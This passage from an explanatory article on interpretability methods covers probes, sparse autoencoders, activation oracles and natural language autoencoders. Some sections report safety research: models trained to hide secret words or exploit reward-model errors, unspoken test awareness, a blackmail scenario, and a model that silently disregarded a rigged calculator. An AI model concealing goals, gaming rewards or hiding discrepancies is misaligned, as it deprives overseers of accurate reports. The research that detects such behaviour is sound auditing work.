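| Concepts | Largest error in the score | Can a person name them? |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 3 | Yes |
| Border and ruler | 0 | Yes |
| The single direction (2, −1) | 0 | No, it mixes border and ruler |

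Border and ruler together are clearly the best choice, but we can only choose them if we know about the ruler. In a real network, nobody knows whether such a set of concepts exists. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level chess model encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers only with 50–65%. Familiar concepts may describe the model least well in the layers closest to its decision, although those layers could also have discarded information that the model no longer needed.

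Accuracy can also require more concepts than a person can take in. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) used the importances of 1,500 discovered concepts to predict how similar a network would rate two pictures, and accounted for more than 87% of the variation. That figure is for all 1,500 concepts, but a person looks at a chart of only the few most important ones.

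A named concept is better for testing a specific suspicion, such as that a model relies on rulers, because it needn't account for the rest of the score and the analyst can check it by adding a ruler to the picture. Someone who claims to have listed the reasons for a decision needs concepts that reproduce the output, and should report how much of the score the displayed concepts leave unexplained. If much is unexplained, it is better to start with directions in the model's internal representation that reproduce the output accurately, then look for their meaning, than to add more familiar concepts and hope that one of them is the missing factor.

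## What information can be read from internal representations?

Researchers have two main ways of looking for meaningful directions in a model's activations. They can choose a property and train a probe to predict it, or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find thousands of directions and then work out what each one stands for.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, we run the model on inputs labelled for some property, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from those activations. The model's parameters stay fixed. We then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs we didn't use for fitting. A linear probe computes v·h + b, like the classifier behind a CAV, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with a hidden layer.

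In the toy network, the activations are h₁ = u + r and h₂ = u − r, where u is the irregular border and r is the ruler. Subtracting or adding them gives

r = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

u = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

A linear probe can therefore detect the ruler perfectly in both models, although only Model A's score depends on it. Reading the activations can show that a particular tool can extract the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which probes recovered properties that were of no use for the model's task.

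A more flexible probe can extract more information, but it may be computing the answer itself. Suppose we want to know whether a photograph has exactly one of the two properties. The activations are (1, 1) or (1, −1) if it does, and (0, 0) or (2, 0) if it doesn't. No straight line separates these two pairs of points, because both pairs have their midpoint at (1, 0). A nonlinear probe can separate them by squaring h₂, which gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Neither Model A nor Model B does any computation like this. If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough training data.

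### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags. A probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

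selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Even the linear probe memorised a lot.

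Control tasks also matter for the choice of layer, because the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one that best represents the property. Analysts usually train one probe per layer and compare the accuracies. For parts of speech, the probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the probe on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the individual word, which helps on both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

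Selectivity doesn't fully isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes were applied to a language model with random parameters. This suggests that control-task accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

The control also has to account for the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which intermediate states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes that could learn only the success rate at each position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of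 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Properties as directions

Linear probes can detect many properties, including sentiment, gender and truthfulness. The linear representation hypothesis explains this by proposing that models represent properties as directions, and that the distance along a direction shows how strongly the property is present. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), one reason to expect this is that networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, which can manipulate a direction with little distortion.

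The toy network's directions for border and ruler, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, and a layer with two activations has no room for a third direction at right angles to both. Real networks seem to get around this limit through superposition, which means storing more properties than there are activations by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two activations uses three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

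a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only property a is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if we treat negative values as zero, we read off only a. If a and b are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we still identify the right properties, but at half their strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at once. This is realistic for language, since a sentence involves very few of the properties a model represents.

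In larger layers, the directions need not overlap much. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of properties a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers must read each property linearly.

Superposition would also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to decide which of 20 other texts activated it. The decisions were right 56.5% of the time for neurons in an ordinary network and 86.6% of the time for neurons in a network designed to have few active at once. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

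The best-known exception to linearity is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A single direction can't keep every day next to both of its neighbours, because the first and last days would be at opposite ends of the line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday on this circle and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday, as though the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found the same shift, but it was small, and the model didn't seem to use it as information about the time of day. The model used a direction outside the circle instead, since moving the activations along that direction changed the hour it predicted.

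*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists other exceptions, such as recurrent networks that encode a word's position in a concentric pattern. The claim that every property has its own direction is almost certainly false. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) sets out a weaker version, in which activations are a sum of nearly independent parts, only some of which are straight lines.

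### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it might be possible to recover the whole set without any labels. An SAE attempts this with two steps:

1. **Encoder:** z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). This turns the activations h into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. **Decoder:** ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. This rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in the amounts given by z.

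Training adjusts both steps to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The sparsity term penalizes using many features for one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training normally keeps every direction at length one, because longer directions would allow smaller amounts and so reduce the penalty without using fewer features. Many recent SAEs drop the sparsity term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

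The sparsity term can favour features that don't correspond to single properties. For the toy network, the obvious dictionary has a border direction, (0.71, 0.71), and a ruler direction, (0.71, −0.71). Compare it with a dictionary that also has the direction (1, 0):

| Photograph | Activations | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, no ruler | (1, 1) | border 1.41 | border 1.41 |
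| Smooth border, ruler | (1, −1) | ruler 1.41 | ruler 1.41 |
| Irregular border, ruler | (2, 0) | border 1.41, ruler 1.41 | combination 2 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every photograph's activations exactly. But for the photograph with both properties, an irregular lesion beside a ruler, the feature amounts add up to about 2.8 with two features and only 2 with three, so the three-feature dictionary has the lower loss. The "ruler" feature in that dictionary is zero for this photograph, although a probe would detect the ruler. Similarly, in a language model, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

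The SAE would be the same for Model A and Model B, since it depends only on their hidden activations. Finding a ruler feature would be no better evidence that the model uses rulers than a successful probe would be.

### Naming the features

A trained SAE provides directions without names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common procedure to label them:

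1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give only this description to a second copy of the language model, and ask it which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of them do.

The share of correct answers is the feature's interpretability score.

A feature can look more consistent than it is when judged only by the examples that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that interpretability scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the top examples, although they still beat those of rival methods. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the 50 image patches that most activated each of the strongest features in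 an aircraft classifier. One feature responded mostly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and its top patches all came from Boeing 737s. The natural label, "landing gear", would therefore be misleading.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested how well SAE features detect the concepts they are labeled with. Across ten concepts, the features ranked a text with the concept above a text without it only about 70% of the time. A direction calculated from 25 sentences, which a language model wrote to contrast texts with and without the concept, did so 89% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the concepts that the features missed.

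### What SAEs have found

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews the features that made SAEs popular. Early work on a one-layer language model found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Researchers later scaled the method to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when it strengthened this feature in a chatbot, the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge. Another feature responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, so it can't simply be detecting a particular word.

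Nobody had to suggest these concepts beforehand, which is the method's main advantage over probes. But a few striking examples don't show that a typical feature is meaningful, or that the model learned it.

### Features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, SAE features from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, even though the copies had learned nothing. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where they kept the trained parameters but gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

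A likely reason is that text consists of many rare, recognisable pieces, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Features in the random networks usually responded to one token or a handful, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score measures whether a feature's inputs have something in common, so a feature that responds only to the word "table" scores well.

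Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true directions were known. They generated each 100-dimensional activation by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well even when most of its directions are wrong.

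Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 model while forcing every feature to stay close to its random starting direction. These SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. With another SAE design, the constrained versions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. These small gaps are limited evidence against SAEs, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58%. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of the method itself, which seems right. A new SAE design should have to beat these random versions by a clear margin.

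### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE that explains 85% of the variance misses the other 15%, which may contain what an investigator is looking for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests from users. Linear probes detected them almost perfectly, even when the prompts used unfamiliar tricks to get around a model's safeguards. A probe that used the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts.

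The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations. These probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones.

An SAE may reconstruct a model's activations almost completely, even though the features that people understand explain much less of them. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". All the SAE's features together explained 99.7% of the variance, but the 15 that clearly responded to particular names explained 31%.

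### Different runs, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn many different features, though they should agree if SAEs found a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a small Pythia model, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

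Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label predicted its activity with 91% accuracy. A single SAE therefore misses features that people could have understood, and training more SAEs recovers the missing features only slowly. After nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

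*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of features with a match falls as dictionaries grow, from 91.8% in dictionaries of 512 features to 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more trivial, with 39% of their labels mentioning fragments of words, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

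The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space. The toy network shows how this can happen. We can describe any of its activations with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), or equally well with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two SAEs that learned different pairs would share no features but would contain the same information. The disagreement is therefore less of a problem for finding out what a layer contains, but it remains a problem for interpreting a particular unstable feature, because another run would have divided the region differently. GPT-2 is a small model, and the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, so the 75% may not carry over to larger models or dictionaries.

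### Known and unknown concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison between SAEs and simpler tools. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on a Gemma model's activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from a list that also included SAE probes. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the list slightly lowered average performance on new data.

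Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. The researchers had expected SAEs to help in each of these conditions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept appearing and then vanished when they tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison.

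Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks begin with an already named concept. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so there is little reason to expect it to beat a probe trained for that concept. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when researchers want to know what makes people click on a headline. Smith and colleagues, for instance, used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They corrected this before running the comparison, although they think they could have found it without SAEs.

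Balasubramanian and Feizi tested discovery without training an SAE. They stored 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, and let a language model search this database for activations similar to a new one. The model had to name the five main concepts in a passage's average activations. On summaries of congressional bills and paragraphs from Wikipedia, its answers covered up to 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as answers based on an SAE. They got good results on the bills only after adding legal documents to the database, which required no retraining. This weakens the claim that discovery requires an SAE, but the SAE they compared against was a general-purpose one, whereas the headline research trained SAEs on the texts it studied.

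## Can a language model describe another model's internal state?

A probe or a sparse autoencoder gives an investigator a direction that someone must still interpret. Researchers have also tried passing activations to a second language model, called the reader, that describes their contents in plain English. The reader is usually a modified copy of the target model, which is the model under study. An activation oracle is a reader that answers questions about the activations. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the reader writes a description without being given a specific question, and another model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone.

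### Training an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the target model's activations into the oracle's prompt. The prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each placeholder stands for one list of activations v. After an early layer, the software adds v to the oracle's own activations h at that position, scaled to the same length:

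new activations = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The researchers fine-tuned the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone they asked for
- yes/no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- predictions of up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations

In each case, the text supplies the correct answer, so training only rewards true answers about things someone can check in the text. An oracle can succeed by recovering nearby words from the activations and answering from those. Training also doesn't teach it to express doubt, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence.

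Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the target model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the target model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

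### From activations to text and back

An NLA doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns activations h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text into an estimate ĥ. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, train the two copies in two stages:

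1. **Warm start.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. **Joint training.** The verbaliser describes new activations. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to its style after the warm start.

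They measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. The warm start typically gives a score of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

Training favours informative descriptions because they raise this score, as the toy network shows. If its four kinds of photograph are equally common, the average activations are (1, 0), and each photograph's activations are at a squared distance of 1 from that average. If the descriptions mention only whether there is a ruler, the best reconstruction is (1.5, −0.5) with a ruler and (0.5, 0.5) without, which gives a squared error of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Mentioning the border as well raises the score to 1.

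The reconstruction error doesn't penalise every falsehood. The reconstructor can ignore a false detail such as "taken in Paris", so adding it needn't increase the error. The verbaliser could even write "irregular border, no ruler" for each smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler, and "smooth border, ruler" for each irregular lesion without one. If the reconstructor learned this code, the score would still be 1, although every claim about those photographs would be false. The warm start and the penalty on wording make such codes less likely.

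### What Anthropic found with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the results to the model's activations, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

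NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

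The best-known results concern whether a model represents a safety test as a test without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the model's internal state showed signs of this 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same on each test.

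These percentages are useful only for comparison. The researchers flagged a transcript if a description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, this procedure flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own written reasoning did.

They also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. An AI agent had to discover this hidden motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

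### Claims that the reconstructor ignores

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge a single claim.

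In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in a published NLA for a Qwen model by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction changed noticeably for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control test the method recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details may be absent from the activations.

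Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, like the one in the toy example. Dingeto then scored the same descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it.

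Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase preserves a false statement's meaning, so it could also preserve a code in which "no ruler" stands for a ruler. A separate reconstructor would be a better test for that kind of code.

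### Could the reader have guessed it from the text?

A true description may still be useless if it only repeats what the investigator can read in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track their NLAs' accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues recreated other researchers' test of whether an oracle can recover information that isn't in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracles had to answer questions about details missing from that prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore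 recovered some of the missing information, but most of their answers were wrong.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the published Qwen3 oracles and found many answers too vague to disprove. When prompted for specifics, the oracles confidently gave invented details. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. A post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which an oracle was asked which of two answers the target model was about to give. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

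An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. The same post describes tests on Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive topics. The oracle came from the same family of models and already knew the censored facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations. But it predicted neighbouring tokens in a model's reasoning better than a language model that saw the same tokens as text, so it did use some information from the activations.

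A model that describes internal states should be compared with a system that sees only the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this comparison for models that report on themselves. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations, which looked like introspection. Simple classifiers trained on the input words alone predicted the labels as well or better.

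The best evidence that NLAs can pass a test of this kind comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, using either the text or only NLA descriptions of its own activations. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions revealed information that the model held but didn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model might have learned little from the NLA.

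### Better readers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to prevent guessing by training oracles on text that the target model wrote itself and avoiding questions that an oracle can answer by recovering nearby text. It reports modest reductions in vagueness and invented details. The accompanying post calls the gains in capability marginal but says the oracles are substantially easier to use.

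Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had another language model reward claims it could confirm and penalise those it could refute. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. In an earlier attempt that used such a reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors mostly by making vaguer claims.

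They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. All their test scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. The reconstruction score kept improving, so it would not have shown this decline.

### Blind spots after fine-tuning

One might expect an oracle to read a fine-tuned model better if it trains on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, trained oracles on different copies, and asked each oracle for the word. The table gives results for models that had trained only on the game and still gave hints:

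| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached those oracles but was missing from their answers. One possible reason is that traces of the word were present throughout training but were never part of a correct answer, so the oracles learned to leave them out. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word.

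This gives auditors a reason to start with an oracle trained on the original model. It also means that the absence of a concept from an oracle's output is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's internal state.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Another option is to describe the difference between two models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

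difference = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They then give the result to a verbaliser trained on the original model. Since both models read the same text, much of the text's contribution should cancel out.

The verbaliser had been trained only on whole activations, so the researchers first checked whether it could interpret sums and differences of them. They used word analogies, such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The result held when they kept only cases where the added word ("woman" in this example) never evoked the answer by itself.

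With Taboo models, descriptions of the differences revealed most of the 20 secret words tested. Further training on differences improved the results, including for models left out of that training. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. The method detected models fine-tuned on harmful advice better than one that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as specialised methods.

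### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a perfect reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it is right about what those activations do. In the toy network, a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler has the activations (1, −1) in both models. The description "smooth border, ruler" is true and allows a perfect reconstruction, but Model A scores the mole 3 because of the ruler and Model B scores it 0. Because the activations are the same in both models, no description of them alone could explain the different scores.

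They make a similar objection to the results on safety tests. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also weaken when researchers made the prompts more realistic. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that it is a belief about being tested.

Their argument is less damaging to the rabbit experiment, where editing the description changed what the model wrote. Reconstruction alone couldn't have shown that. Still, the experiment can't rule out that the added vector worked like an extra instruction to write about a mouse.

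*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and measuring how often a behaviour occurs. For example, one claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affects whether a model misstates the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits an investigator thought worth trying.

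Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other activation-based methods predicted the effects of such edits no better than a method that used only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbaliser wouldn't help determine whether a model would have reached another verdict without the ruler.

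### How to check a description

The warm start teaches a verbaliser to write fluently, so fluency is no evidence that a description is true. The reconstructor can't independently check the description either, because it learned to interpret that particular verbaliser's text. An independent check needs evidence that neither model produced, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim.

One can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input. To check a claim that the activations contain some information, one can train a probe on labelled examples and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. Dingeto made such checks more reliable by training the target model to keep chosen facts easy to decode. In a small Pythia model, a separate probe then ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%. When Dingeto altered descriptions to contain false claims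 but still get high reconstruction scores, the probe ranked true claims higher 95% of the time. Without the special training, that figure fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. The method covers only facts chosen in advance and requires access to the target model's training.

A claim about why a model gave an answer needs evidence about the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with a method that traces how sparse-autoencoder features affect one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it had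 a stronger effect on the final answer than the calculator's result did.

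## How can one show that an internal representation drives a decision?

Describing the toy network's activations can't distinguish Model A from Model B. To find out whether a representation affects the output, researchers change it and rerun the rest of the network. They can remove part of the activations (ablation), copy activations from one run into another (activation patching) or add a direction to them (steering).

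### Removing, copying and adding

To remove a direction v from the activations h, we subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

The toy network's ruler direction is (1, −1). Removing it from a ruler photograph, or adding it to a photograph without a ruler, has these effects:

| Photograph | Intervention | Activations | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
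| Smooth border, ruler | Remove ruler | (1, −1) → (0, 0) | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Irregular border, ruler | Remove ruler | (2, 0) → (1, 1) | 4 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Irregular border, no ruler | Add ruler | (1, 1) → (2, 0) | 1 → 4 | 2 → 2 |

Removing the ruler lowers Model A's score by 3 and leaves Model B's unchanged.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the removed component. Here we set the ruler component to zero, its value in a photograph without a ruler. In a real network, zero may be an unusual value, so researchers often use the component's average or its value on another input. If half of all photographs contain a ruler, the average is half the component's value in a photograph with a ruler, and substituting it lowers Model A's score by only 1.5.

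Researchers can use activation patching without a known direction. They run the model on a "clean" input that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that doesn't, then copy one component's activations from one run into the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

Munigety also used patching on GPT-2's name task, in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. The corrupted sentence had the same structure but different names. The output was the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, and the effect of a patch was

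recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each layer has several attention heads, units that move information between words. Copying the activations of one head in layer 9 closed the whole gap (a recovery of 1.02). When Munigety reworded the sentences, the head's recovery was still 0.96.

### Necessary, sufficient or normally used

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

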